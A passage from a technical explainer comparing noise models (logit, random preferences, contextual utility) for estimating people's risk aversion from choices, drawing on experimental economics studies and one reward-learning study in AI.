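The peak around 0.32 is much narrower than the one around 2, where the predicted rate hardly changes with ω and a wide range of coefficients fits almost as well as the best one. As a result, the learner puts about 88% of the probability above the turning point of 0.75, even if the person's true coefficient is 0.32. More choices between the same two options would narrow both peaks but would not show which one is right. A prior that gave high coefficients much less weight could put most of the probability below the turning point instead.

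For a person who gambles 5 times out of 100, the same learner's posterior has a single peak at 0.75, with about 95% of the weight between 0.5 and 1.1. This looks like a precise estimate, and would look more so after 1,000 choices at the same rate. But the posterior is narrow only because every other coefficient fits even worse than 0.75. A developer who looked only at its width would miss the problem, but could find it by comparing the predicted gambling rate with the actual one.

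The likelihood can also have two peaks when real people answer many questions. Keffert and Schweizer used the Danish data to fit a rule with logit noise on certainty equivalents, whose choice probabilities aren't monotone in ω for most of those pairs either. One participant answered three of the four blocks as if ω were above 1.16, and the fourth as if it were between 0.15 and 0.65. That suggests a coefficient near 1. The likelihood has a peak there, but it has a higher one at 3.23, which became the estimate. Keffert and Schweizer attribute this mostly to the rule's non-monotonicity. When every choice probability is monotone in ω, the likelihood has only one peak for any fixed amount of noise.

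### Why random preferences keep people in order

In a random-preference model, a person takes x over $5 when a shock brings their coefficient below the indifference level of 0.185. Someone with a central coefficient of 0.5 needs a shock below −0.315, while someone with a central coefficient of 2 needs one below −1.815. Any shock that would make the second person gamble would also make the first person gamble, but shocks between −1.815 and −0.315 would affect only the first person's choice. The more cautious person must therefore gamble less often.

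Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this holds for every pair of options that a preference parameter puts in order. Their proof uses only the fact that, as ω rises, people switch from the riskier option to the safer one and never switch back. It doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, the family of utility functions, or the size of the utility gap, so it doesn't matter that the gap closes.

The effect on the standing example is large. With λ at about 3.6, the value that matches the logit rule at ω = 0.5, the random-preference model predicts that people choose x over $5 at these rates:

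| Risk-aversion coefficient | Logit rule | Random preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 12% |
| 1 | 23% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | Under 1% |

Under the logit rule, two values of ω fit a gambling rate of 33% and none fit a rate of 5%. Now the 33% rate fits only ω ≈ 0.38, and the 5% rate fits ω ≈ 1.0. Someone who never gambles has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of ω. This is inconvenient but fair to the evidence, since such choices put no upper limit on how cautious the person might be.

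This ordering assumes that people have the same amount of noise. If a person with ω = 0.5 has λ = 3.6 and a person with ω = 1 has λ = 1, the first takes the gamble 25% of the time and the second 31%. This is consistent with the ordering because the more cautious person is also more erratic.

### Should the order hold for every pair?

Keffert and Schweizer accept that the logit rule on expected utility has a serious problem, but object to requiring monotone choice probabilities for every ordered pair. Their example has two gambles, each with three equally likely outcomes. One pays 4, 9 or 12 and the other pays 4, 10 or 10. Under CRRA, people with a coefficient below 4.91 prefer the first, riskier gamble and people above that prefer the second, so the pair is ordered.

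But an extremely risk-averse person judges a gamble almost entirely by its worst outcome, which is $4 in both cases, so the two gambles are nearly equally good for such a person. Keffert and Schweizer measure the difference with the compensating premium, the amount one would have to add to every payoff of the less attractive gamble to make the person indifferent. For people who prefer the safer gamble, the premium is largest at ω = 6, where it is less than a tenth of a cent, and it shrinks towards zero beyond that.

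The same thing can happen with mean-preserving spreads. If we change the $12 to $11, both gambles pay $8 on average, and every risk-averse person prefers the gamble that pays $4, $10 or $10. The compensating premium is about 2.5 cents at ω = 1.5, 0.5 cents at ω = 5 and 0.01 cents at ω = 10. If people make more mistakes when less is at stake, the person with ω = 10 should choose close to randomly here, and a rule that predicted this would be partly right. Keffert and Schweizer trace the idea to 1981 work by Ross and by Kihlstrom and colleagues, who found that a higher coefficient doesn't always mean a stronger dislike of extra risk when both options are risky.

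They therefore propose a weaker test, which requires a choice rule to be monotone only for pairs in which the compensating premium keeps moving in favour of the safer option as ω rises. This excludes the pairs above but keeps most of those that researchers use. Pairs of a gamble and a sure amount always meet the condition. Under CRRA and CARA, pairs of two-prize gambles also meet it if the chances are the same in both gambles and the safer gamble's prizes are closer together. All the Danish pairs meet it.

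The logit rule on expected utility fails this weaker test too. To make gamble x as good as the sure $5, we would have to add about $1.60 to both of its payoffs for a person with ω = 0.5, $2.31 for one with ω = 0.75 and $3.54 for one with ω = 2. By this measure, the last person's preference for the $5 is more than twice as strong as the first person's, but the logit rule raises the chance of gambling from 25% to 33%. The utility gap shrinks as ω rises even though people aren't getting closer to indifference, so the objection doesn't justify the rule's prediction.

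Some rules that add noise to amounts of money do give more risk-averse people a higher chance of choosing safely. Keffert and Schweizer designed one to do this by applying the noise to the compensating premium. Under CARA, this is the same as adding noise to certainty equivalents. Under CRRA the two differ, and noise on certainty equivalents reliably has this effect only when one option is a sure amount. In a choice between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000, the difference between the certainty equivalents starts to shrink once ω exceeds 1.67, while the compensating premium keeps growing.

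Random preferences also have a weakness, which is that the model's predictions depend only on which option a person prefers, not how strongly. With λ = 3.6, it predicts that someone with ω = 10 will choose $4, $10 or $10 over $4, $9 or $12 practically every time. If we lower the $4 in the safer gamble to $3.99, everyone prefers the riskier gamble, whatever their coefficient, and the predicted chance of choosing it jumps from almost zero to one. Keffert and Schweizer use a similar pair to show how sharply the predictions can change when the worst payoff changes slightly. Real people seem unlikely to respond to a missing cent in this way. An experiment with such pairs could test whether choice probabilities depend on the strength of a preference or only on its direction.

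## Does estimating each person's noise remove the bias?

Most of the examples so far gave the learner a fixed precision parameter λ, or one value for everybody. Defenders of the logit rule argue that this causes much of the bias. If the learner estimates both λ and the risk-aversion coefficient ω for each person, a large λ can make up for small utility gaps. Estimating both works well when all the choices come from one set of similar questions, but not when the learner uses its estimates to predict choices at other stakes.

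### How a personal λ makes up for small gaps

In one question in the Danish data, participants chose between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 kroner and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000 kroner. The table applies the logit rule to this choice for people with different coefficients. The third column uses λ = 0.275, the value Keffert and Schweizer get by fitting one ω and one λ to all 253 participants.

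| ω | Utility gap (riskier minus safer) | Chance of the riskier gamble at λ = 0.275 | λ that makes this chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.5 | 11% | 0.29 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 42% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | −0.10 | 49% | 21 |
| 2 | −0.0094 | 50% | 233 |

With the shared λ, the learner predicts that someone with ω = 2 will choose almost at random. If a real person with that coefficient nearly always takes the safer gamble, the learner can fit their choices only by lowering its estimate of ω. With a personal λ of 233, it can keep the estimate at 2.

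Keffert and Schweizer credit this argument to a 2018 survey by Barseghyan, Molinari, O'Donoghue and Teitelbaum. According to the survey, non-monotone choice probabilities matter less when the learner estimates noise and risk aversion together. They matter most when the learner gives many people different risk-aversion coefficients but the same noise level.

The defence is strongest for people who never contradict themselves. *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model* (Conte and Hey, 2018) considers someone who chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and otherwise $1, then faces the same choice with the chance of $60 raised to 30%. A person would be indifferent at an ω of 0.19 in the first choice and 0.80 in the second, so taking the $5 both times shows only that their ω is above 0.80. A logit learner with a fixed λ still estimates a single finite ω. If the learner can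 also raise λ, it can bring the probability of both choices arbitrarily close to 1 at any ω above 0.80, and it then correctly concludes, as a random-preference learner would, only that ω is above 0.80.

### One scale or several

Estimating λ also removes the dependence on the unit of money, at least under maximum likelihood. Multiplying every payoff by k has the same effect as multiplying λ by k^(1−ω), so for any candidate ω the learner can divide λ by that factor and recover the same probabilities. The highest likelihood it can reach at each ω is therefore the same in dollars and in cents, and so is its estimate of ω. In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey call this common scaling and conclude that non-monotonicity does not threaten the estimate in this case.

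A Bayesian learner gets the same protection only with a suitable prior on λ. If the prior is flat over λ, switching from dollars to cents multiplies the posterior odds of ω = 1 against ω = 0 by 100. A prior flat over log λ avoids this.

The argument holds only if every payoff in the data changes by the same factor. Suppose a person takes x over a sure $2.80 half the time and over a sure $5 a quarter of the time, and does the same when all payoffs are 100 times larger. From either set of choices alone, a logit learner that fits λ estimates ω = 0.5. If it pools the two sets and fits a single λ, its estimate of ω moves towards 1, to about 0.95, as in the earlier example of pooled stakes.

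Conte and Hey acknowledge this second case, finding that estimates may be distorted when the learner imposes one error scale on groups of questions with different effective scales. Their remedy is to let the noise differ between groups, which takes only a few extra parameters. In the example, setting λ to about 1 for the small stakes and 0.1 for the large ones brings the estimate back to 0.5. So estimating one λ per person doesn't always remove the bias, and a learner may need several for the same person.

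### A test on 253 people

Keffert and Schweizer tested the defence on the Danish data, which consist of four blocks of ten questions. Of the 253 participants, 116 answered all 40 questions and the rest answered 24. The indifference levels run from −1.84 to 2.21, so any estimate outside that range depends more on the formula than on the choices.

They fitted CRRA utility with five kinds of noise: logit noise on expected utility, noise on certainty equivalents, noise on the compensating premium, random preferences and contextual utility. Every model also had a tremble, the chance of picking the option one didn't mean to pick. They fitted each model twice, once with the same λ and tremble for everybody and once with separate values for each person. Each person had their own ω in both versions.

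Under the logit rule, estimating each participant's noise separately, rather than using shared noise, changed the estimate of ω by more than 0.2 for 164 of the 253 participants. In each of the other four models, it changed the estimate by no more than 0.2 for at least 199 participants. With shared noise, the logit estimates all fell between −1 and 1, which made everyone with a coefficient above 1 look less cautious.

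The table above explains the upper end of the squeeze. The lower end probably has the opposite cause. For someone with ω = −1, the utility gap in that question is about 3 million, so a model with a shared λ that suits ordinary participants gives such a risk-seeking person almost no chance of making a safe choice. If they make one anyway, the learner has to treat it as a tremble or raise its estimate of ω.

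When each person had their own noise level, the logit estimates largely agreed with those of the other four models, especially between −1.84 and 2.21. This is the best evidence for the defence. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that the logit rule with shared noise is the one to avoid among the ten versions they tried.

They also counted, for each model, how many participants it fitted at least as well as any of the others.

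| Noise model | Best fit with personal noise | Best fit with shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit on expected utility | 99 | 32 |
| Certainty equivalents | 60 | 63 |
| Compensating premium | 104 | 47 |
| Random preference | 102 | 51 |
| Contextual utility | 68 | 60 |

The logit rule goes from clearly last to nearly level with the leaders. The first column adds up to 433 because of ties. The choices of 38 people fit some CRRA coefficient without error, so every model can match them perfectly. The counts for shared noise differ slightly from the paper's text, which ranks contextual utility first and certainty equivalents second, but a difference of three people is too small to matter.

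Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, since nobody knows the participants' true coefficients. Models that estimate each person's noise can also attribute almost any choice to it. Three participants always chose the safer gamble, and in the questions with two sure amounts they always chose the smaller one. Perhaps they ticked the same side of the page throughout. The models fit their choices perfectly by treating them as extreme risk seekers who always pick the opposite of what they want. An adviser that used these estimates would put their savings into the riskiest assets available, even though they never chose the riskier gamble.

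### When the noise model is wrong

Conte and Hey used simulated choices to check whether the logit rule recovers true coefficients when the learner also estimates λ. They generated 1,000 sets of answers to the Danish questions from a logit model with ω = 0.661, and another 1,000 from a random-preference model with an average ω of 0.752. They then fitted both models to both kinds of data.

| Model that generated the choices | True ω | Average logit estimate | Average random-preference estimate |
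|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Random preference | 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |

Each model gives accurate estimates from data it generated, but both are biased on the other's data. When people have random preferences, the logit estimate is 10% too low even though the learner estimates λ, and the error is about five times the variation between simulations. A random-preference learner fitted to logit data makes a smaller error in the other direction. These errors undermine Conte and Hey's conclusion that the logit rule is safe to use. They are much less serious than the squeeze under shared noise, but more data won't remove them.

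The simulations do support another of their points. On the real Danish data, the logit rule gives a lower coefficient than the random-preference model, but we'd see a gap in that direction whichever model was true, so the gap alone doesn't show that the logit rule is biased downward. The two numbers also describe different things, since the logit coefficient is fixed and the random-preference number is the average of a coefficient that varies.

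All the simulated people had the same ω and the same noise, so the exercise can't show how well the rule compares people with different risk attitudes.

### What it costs to estimate two parameters

Estimating λ for each person makes ω harder to pin down. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, illustrate this with two pairs of gambles from a set that researchers often use:

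- A pays 18 with probability 37% and otherwise 41, while B pays 8 with probability 2% and otherwise 56.
- C pays 27 with probability 76% and otherwise 47, while D pays 29 with probability 12% and otherwise 45.

Under the power form of CRRA utility, m^(1−ω), a risk-averse person with ω = 0.2 and λ = 0.12 chooses B over A 74% of the time and D over C 63% of the time. A risk-seeking person with ω = −0.2 and λ = 0.0188 makes these choices at the same rates, to the nearest percentage point. In principle the two pairs identify both parameters, but no realistic number of choices would be enough to tell these people apart, so a learner could easily classify a risk-averse person as a risk seeker.

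B and D have much higher averages than their alternatives, so both people prefer them. We can therefore learn little from their choices except the product of λ and the utility gap, and many combinations of ω and λ give the same product.

The trade-off also makes λ a poor measure of how consistent someone is. Olschewski and colleagues compare the same two people on a gamble that pays 80 or 20 with equal chance. Each person can instead take a sure amount about two units below what the gamble is worth to them. If both have λ = 1, the risk-averse person takes the gamble 68% of the time and the risk-seeking person 99% of the time. For the two to look equally consistent, the risk-seeking person's λ has to be 0.15.

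Putting utility on a standard scale weakens the link between the estimates of consistency and risk attitude. In simulations, Olschewski and colleagues found that this improved the estimates of consistency but could worsen those of risk attitude.

### Anne, Bob and three times the stakes

Sung and Wincelberg prove that, under CRRA or CARA utility, giving each person their own noise can't rule out reversals, however accurate the learner's estimates are. They define a reversal as a case where the more risk-averse of two people is less likely to choose the safer of two options, when the riskier option is a mean-preserving spread of the safer one.

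In their example, Anne is more risk averse than Bob, with a CRRA coefficient of 0.8 to his 0.3, and less noisy. The noise in each person's utility comparisons is normally distributed, with a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob. The last column of the table, calculated from the same parameters, gives the multiple of the original stakes at which Bob overtakes Anne.

| Choice | Anne chooses safely | Bob chooses safely | Anne, stakes tripled | Bob, stakes tripled | Bob overtakes at |
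|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or an even chance of $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% | 1.96 times |
| $10, or an even chance of $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% | 1.65 times |
| $14, or an even chance of $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% | 1.16 times |

At the original stakes, Anne makes more safe choices than Bob, as she should. When the stakes are tripled, Bob makes more, though neither person's preferences have changed. In the last row, a 16% increase in the stakes is enough to reverse their order.

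With these coefficients, the ratio of Bob's utility gap to Anne's grows with the square root of the stakes, while the ratio of their noise levels stays the same, so making Bob noisier only delays the crossover. Doubling the standard deviation of his noise quadruples each multiple in the last column.

The example also shows that ranking people by their estimated ω can be misleading. At tripled stakes, Bob chose the safe option more often in every question, yet a learner that had seen only those choices would have concluded that he was the more risk tolerant of the two.

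Sung and Wincelberg prove that using a different noise distribution for each person does not remove the bias if the distributions are smooth. They construct a reversal in two steps. They first raise the stakes until Bob's utility gap is many times Anne's. Then they replace the risky gamble with a lottery that usually gives the safe option and occasionally the risky one, which shrinks both gaps but leaves their ratio unchanged. When a person's gap is close to zero, their chance of choosing safely is roughly 50% plus a fixed slope times the gap. Bob therefore chooses safely more often than Anne if the ratio of his gap to hers is greater than the ratio of her slope to his.

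Reversals constructed this way may be tiny, because both people end up choosing nearly at random. The theorem guarantees that reversals exist but puts no lower limit on their size. When the two people's noise has the same shape and differs only in scale, as with Anne and Bob, the second step is unnecessary and the reversals can be large.

The result also holds when noise varies between pairs of options, provided that similar pairs have similar noise. Sung and Wincelberg construct noise that makes everyone's choice probabilities independent of the stakes, and some reversals remain. So giving a person a separate λ for each stake level, which corrected the estimate in the earlier example, doesn't guarantee that more cautious people always choose more cautiously.

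The theorem doesn't cover two kinds of model. In the first, people choose their preferred option with a fixed probability, however small the utility gap, so no reversals occur as long as Anne's probability is higher than Bob's. The second, contextual utility, doesn't meet the condition that similar pairs of gambles have similar noise. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize barely changes a gamble, but it greatly widens the range of outcomes and therefore increases the noise.

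### Why both sides can be right

The theorem depends on the curvature of each person's utility function, measured by its second derivative u″. A small risk around a sum of money m reduces a person's expected utility by about half the variance times the absolute value of u″(m). The ratio of Bob's u″ to Anne's therefore compares how much the same small risk reduces each person's expected utility. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals are unavoidable exactly when this ratio has no upper limit.

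For CRRA utility with coefficients a for Anne and b for Bob, the ratio is

u_B″(m) / u_A″(m) = (b/a) · m^(a−b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, this is 0.375·√m, which is about 1.2 at $10 and about 12 at $1,000, and keeps growing as m increases. The standard deviation of Bob's noise is 1.41 times Anne's, so small risks produce reversals once the sums exceed about $14.

But the ratio has an upper limit if the payoffs do. In an experiment where nobody can win more than $60, it never exceeds 2.9. If Bob's noise were at least 2.9 times Anne's, she would be at least as likely as he is to choose the safer option in every such comparison. For the same to hold with payoffs of up to $1 million, his noise would have to be 375 times hers. With that difference, on bets of a few dollars, either he would be choosing practically at random or she would almost never make a mistake.

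The two sides don't really contradict each other, because they address different problems. Conte and Hey, like Keffert and Schweizer, focus on estimating people's coefficients from a given set of questions. Estimating each person's noise helps with that, because the learner can match λ to the size of each person's utility gaps in those questions. Sung and Wincelberg focus on what the fitted models predict across all possible gambles, including ones with much larger payoffs.

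The Danish question shows both effects. Suppose one participant has ω = 0.5 and takes the riskier gamble 10% of the time, while another has ω = 1 and takes it 5% of the time. Giving each person their own λ, about 0.29 for the first and 2.4 for the second, fits both perfectly. At ten times the stakes, the fitted models predict that the first person will take the riskier gamble about 0.1% of the time and the second will still take it 5% of the time.

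Real people don't seem to behave like this in general. Sung and Wincelberg cite an experiment Bruner published in 2017 in which more risk-averse participants were less likely to choose the riskier of two gambles with the same average payoff.

### Utility functions that avoid the problem

Sung and Wincelberg would keep the noise and replace the utility function. One option is the equicautious HARA family, in which a person's absolute risk aversion at a sum m is 1/(α + βm). Everybody has the same β, and people with a lower α are more risk averse. With β = 1, utility is log(α + m), as if each person had log utility and α dollars of their own. If α is 1 for Anne and 10 for Bob, the curvature ratio is ((1 + m)/(10 + m))², which is always below 1, so Anne and Bob never produce a reversal, even with equal noise.

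Another option is to model everyone's utility as a weighted average of the same two functions, one more cautious than the other, and estimate only the weight. Sung and Wincelberg recommend two CARA functions (sum-ex utility) or two CRRA functions (sum-power utility), with coefficients set to the lowest and highest risk aversion the researcher considers plausible. If Anne puts a weight of 0.8 on the cautious function and Bob puts 0.3 on it, his curvature is never more than 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times hers. Some pairs of noise levels then rule out reversals at all stakes, but others can still cause them.

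These families have a drawback for a learner that predicts decisions about large sums. In the HARA family, everyone's relative risk aversion approaches 1/β as payoffs grow. With sum-power utility, it approaches the lower of the two coefficients. The families therefore imply that people who differ over small bets have almost the same attitude to very large ones, which may not be true. The more flexible expo-power function, which researchers use to let relative risk aversion change with the stakes, still implies reversals.

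### Noise measured in money

When the noise applies to certainty equivalents or compensating premiums, the gaps between options are similar in size at low and high ω. This is probably why Keffert and Schweizer found that shared noise did little harm under either rule.

Under CRRA, certainty-equivalent noise still fails to keep people in order of risk aversion on 36 of the 40 Danish questions, and the other four are choices between two sure amounts. When Keffert and Schweizer fitted one coefficient to everybody, the likelihood was highest at a sensible value of ω but began to rise again at high values. A program that started its search at those high values could have moved away from the highest peak.

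Premium-based noise avoids these problems, but with more than two options it can predict that people choose a worse option more often than a better one. Suppose someone with ω = 2 chooses between a sure $4, an even chance of $1 or $10, and an even chance of $2 or $3. They value these at $4, $1.82 and $2.40. But the second option would be as good as the sure $4 if $1.42 were added to each of its payoffs, while the third would need $1.56. (These figures correct an apparent misprint in the paper, which gives ω as 4 and the last premium as 2.56.) At λ = 1, the rule predicts that the person will choose their least favourite option 17% of the time and their second favourite 14% of the time. Keffert and Schweizer describe a version that corrects this ordering, but its probabilities jump at certain values of ω.

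Sung and Wincelberg prove that certainty-equivalent noise doesn't prevent reversals either, under CARA or CRRA. This is consistent with Keffert and Schweizer's defence of the same rule under CARA, because they test it on different pairs. The unavoidable reversals come from pairs in which both options are risky, including pairs with the same worst outcome, which Keffert and Schweizer's weaker test leaves out.

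### Fitted noise in reward learning

AI researchers have also tested whether estimating λ helps. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people moving around a small grid of coloured cells. The learner had to work out the reward for each colour from three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and the point at which the person stopped a robot.

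The learner first estimated λ from 20 pieces of feedback on four reward functions it already knew. When the simulated people followed the logit rule but were very noisy, estimating λ worked much better than assuming λ = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true λ.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Fitting λ helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, though the learner often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Fitting λ didn't help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances, which is the bias closest to a mistake about gambles because it distorts probabilities.

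In a study with seven real users, fitting λ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. Fitting λ made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes, and helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

The calibration step would be hard to copy for risk attitudes. A developer could ask someone to choose as if only the average payoff mattered (ω = 0) and estimate λ from their mistakes, but that λ would be wrong for someone whose own choices are cautious. In the Danish question at the start of this section, a 10% error rate requires a λ of about 0.004 at ω = 0 and 0.29 for a moderately cautious person (ω = 0.5), so the calibrated value would be about 70 times too low for that person. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar problem with optimism, where the best-fitting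 λ varied from one reward function to another.

They also advise developers who can't estimate λ well to guess too low. If λ is too high, the learner becomes overconfident and treats mistakes as evidence. In their simulations, guessing too low did much less harm. They add a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function maximises the likelihood at any λ. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability, which also depends on the reward function. The choice between $11 and $10 is a counterexample, because a learner with λ = 1 would infer that someone with ω = 0.5 who always takes the $11 is risk neutral, or even risk seeking.

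An error in λ in either direction can substantially distort the estimate of a person's risk attitude. If a person takes gamble x over the sure $5 a quarter of the time, a logit learner with λ = 1 estimates their ω at about 0.48 (taking the lower of the two solutions). With λ = 2 the estimate falls to 0.29, and with λ = 0.5 it rises to 0.75.

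## Do random-preference or contextual models read people more accurately?

Random preferences and contextual utility both avoid the logit rule's problems with units and stakes, but each has a drawback. A random-preference model doesn't account for how much a choice matters to the person. Contextual utility does, but only relative to a range of outcomes that somebody has to define. Experiments comparing the models haven't shown that one is clearly better.

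### What random preferences ignore

Every risk-averse person prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150, and also to an even chance of $99 or $101. Both gambles are mean-preserving spreads of the sure amount, so a person is indifferent between the sure $100 and either gamble when their risk-aversion coefficient is zero. A random-preference model predicts that people take either gamble only when their coefficient happens to fall below zero, so it gives both gambles the same probability of being chosen. But a person with a coefficient of ω = 0.5 would lose the equivalent of $6.70 by taking the first gamble and only a quarter of a cent by taking the second.

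The table shows how often each rule predicts that people will gamble. Each rule's λ gives a 25% chance of choosing gamble x (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) over a sure $5 at ω = 0.5. λ is 1 for the logit rule, about 3.6 for random preferences and about 13.5 for contextual utility.

| Gamble against a sure $100 | ω | Logit | Random preference | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or $150 | 0.5 | 34% | 14% | 29% |
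| $50 or $150 | 1 | 46% | 3% | 15% |
| $99 or $101 | 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| $99 or $101 | 1 | 50% | 3% | 49% |

The logit rule puts the two people in the wrong order on the first gamble. Random preferences put them in the right order but predict that they will be just as careful over a quarter of a cent as over several dollars. Contextual utility does better here because it predicts nearly random choices only when almost nothing is at stake.

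Suppose a learner gives equal weight to ω = 0.5 and ω = 1, then sees someone take the gamble that pays $99 or $101 once. A random-preference learner would then favour ω = 0.5 by 5.3 to 1, while a contextual learner would favour it by only 1.01 to 1. If the person didn't care about a fraction of a cent, the random-preference learner would have no good reason to infer that they are less cautious.

If the coefficient can never fall below zero, the model predicts that a risk-averse person never takes a mean-preserving spread, so a single such choice has a probability of zero unless the learner adds a tremble. Sung and Wincelberg leave random-preference models out of their main analysis because these models can't describe how people's choices between options of this kind vary.

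The same insensitivity explains why, in the earlier example, a missing cent reversed the model's prediction for a very risk-averse person. Apesteguia and Ballester show that a gamble's certainty equivalent approaches its worst payoff as ω rises. Tiny differences between worst payoffs can therefore decide which option the person prefers.

A random-preference learner's estimates of risk attitudes don't depend on units or stakes, and obvious choices don't affect them. These are substantial advantages if the learner has to pool many kinds of decisions. The drawback is that it treats trivial and serious mistakes as equally informative.

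### Scaled-down gambles and extra parameters

Another test of random preferences comes from the common ratio effect, a pattern related to the Allais paradox. Suppose someone chooses between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the same as the first, with every chance of winning divided by four. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers the $30 option in the first choice should also prefer it in the second, but many people switch to the $40 option.

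*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) explains how noise affects this test. If people have random preferences and always maximise expected utility, they choose the $30 option equally often in both choices. Under the logit rule, dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, so the second choice is noisier. With ω = 0.5 and the values of λ above, the logit rule predicts people will choose the $30 option 70% of the time in the first choice and 55% in the second. Contextual utility predicts 71% and 56%, and the random-preference model predicts 73% for both.

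According to a survey that Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite, 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect. This is a problem for random preferences combined with expected utility. The other two rules can explain a fall like the one above as noise, but not a change in which option the majority prefers. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied that stricter test to the same studies, they found a common ratio effect in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. Newer data they examined suggest some caution, because the two rates were 10% each in an experiment that used a wider range of payoffs and probabilities.

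So part of the problem lies with expected utility, not with the noise. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, similarly found that for most individuals, random noise around expected utility could not explain departures from the independence axiom, the assumption behind the equal preferences in this example.

Letting people weight probabilities unevenly, as in rank-dependent utility, makes a random-preference model harder to specify. Under expected utility with CRRA, each pair of gambles has one level of risk aversion at which a person is indifferent between them, and a learner can calculate it in advance. Probability weighting makes that level depend on the weighting parameter too, so the learner has to recalculate it for every parameter value it tries.

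The difficulty is greater if the learner doesn't assume a utility family such as CRRA. Wilcox illustrates this with payoffs of £0, £10, £20 and £30. We can fix the utilities of £0 and £10 at 0 and 1 and let two random amounts, g₁ and g₂, determine the others, so u(20) = 1 + g₁ and u(30) = 1 + g₁ + g₂. To predict a choice between gambles over three of these payoffs, we need the distribution of one ratio, the utility gain from the middle payoff to the best divided by the gain from the worst to the middle.

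| Payoffs in the choice | Ratio the model needs |
|---|---|
| £0, £10, £20 | g₁ |
| £0, £10, £30 | g₁ + g₂ |
| £10, £20, £30 | g₂ / g₁ |
| £0, £20, £30 | g₂ / (1 + g₁) |

An assumption about g₁ and g₂ fixes the distributions of all four ratios. Wilcox found one that gives convenient formulas for the first three ratios but not the fourth, so a quarter of the data had to be dropped. Logit and contextual models don't have this problem. It makes random preferences harder to estimate but isn't evidence that people lack them, and Wilcox notes that simulation could get around it. *The Multivariate Random Preference Estimator for Switching Multiple Price List Data* later presented a way to estimate several random parameters together.

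### Where contextual utility's guarantee ends

Contextual utility guarantees that, with equal λ, the more risk-averse of two people is more likely to reject a mean-preserving spread. But Wilcox proves this only for pairs with three possible payoffs. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with five:

| Payoff | $0 | $10 | $50 | $90 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 10% | 40% | – | 40% | 10% |
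| Safer gamble | 5% | – | 90% | – | 5% |

Both gambles pay $50 on average. With λ = 13.5, contextual utility predicts that people will choose the riskier one 25% of the time at ω = 0.5, 22% at ω = 0.7 and 26% at ω = 0.9. The person with ω = 0.9 is the most risk averse of the three but also the most likely to choose the riskier gamble.

This happens because the model puts the worst payoff at 0 and the best at 1, and more risk aversion moves everything in between closer to 1. At ω = 0.7, the $10 payoff is at 0.50 and the $50 payoff is at 0.81. At ω = 0.9, they are at 0.79 and 0.93. The $10 payoff has risen more, so the riskier gamble no longer looks as bad. This can't happen with only three payoffs, because only one lies between the worst and the best. The error here is only a few percentage points, much less than the logit rule's errors on the standing example, but it means that contextual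 utility can't guarantee the right order for investments or treatments with many possible outcomes.

The range may be a bigger problem. If we add a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million to gamble x, a person with ω = 0.5 should still clearly prefer the sure $5. But the range of utilities becomes about 150 times wider, and the predicted chance of choosing the gamble rises from 25% to 49.8%. Decisions about pension funds and house purchases usually have extreme but very unlikely outcomes, so an AI system that models them would face this problem constantly. A developer could ignore outcomes below some probability, but the estimated risk attitude would then depend on the cut-off.

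The range can also make a better option look worse. Wilcox describes a risk-neutral person and three gambles:

- C is worth 162 on average and pays between 0 and 200.
- D is worth 160 on average and pays between 100 and 300.
- E is worth 150 on average and pays between 100 and 400.

With λ = 13.5, contextual utility predicts that the person will choose D over E 61% of the time but C over E only 60% of the time, although C is the best of the three. The wider range in the comparison of C with E adds more noise than C's extra value can offset. Wilcox sees this flexibility as an advantage because experiments have found such context effects. However, it prevents a learner from ranking options by how reliably a person chooses each of them over the same alternative.

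### Which rule fits and predicts best?

The most direct comparison of all three rules is Wilcox's analysis of the Hey and Orme data. It used 12,000 choices, made on two separate days and split equally among three sets of payoffs. Wilcox let utility take any increasing shape and allowed both utility and noise to differ between people.

An earlier section reported that contextual utility beat strong utility when both models used two sets of payoffs to predict choices in the third. The next table adds random preferences and gives the results for expected utility. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

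| Noise model | Log-likelihood when fitted to all three sets | Log-likelihood when predicting the third set |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −5,311 | −2,409 |
| Random preference | −5,348 | −2,357 |
| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −2,303 |

When fitted to all the data, the three models perform nearly equally well, with each giving the choices people actually made a geometric mean probability of about 64%. They differ more in predicting new choices, where this figure was 54.8% for logit, 55.5% for random preferences and 56.2% for contextual utility. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model predicted rather poorly. Contextual utility's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but random preferences' lead over logit was only borderline significant.

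The noise model also mattered more for prediction than the theory of preferences. Changing the noise model improved the predictive log-likelihood by up to 113 points, while replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility improved it by at most 21 under these three noise models.

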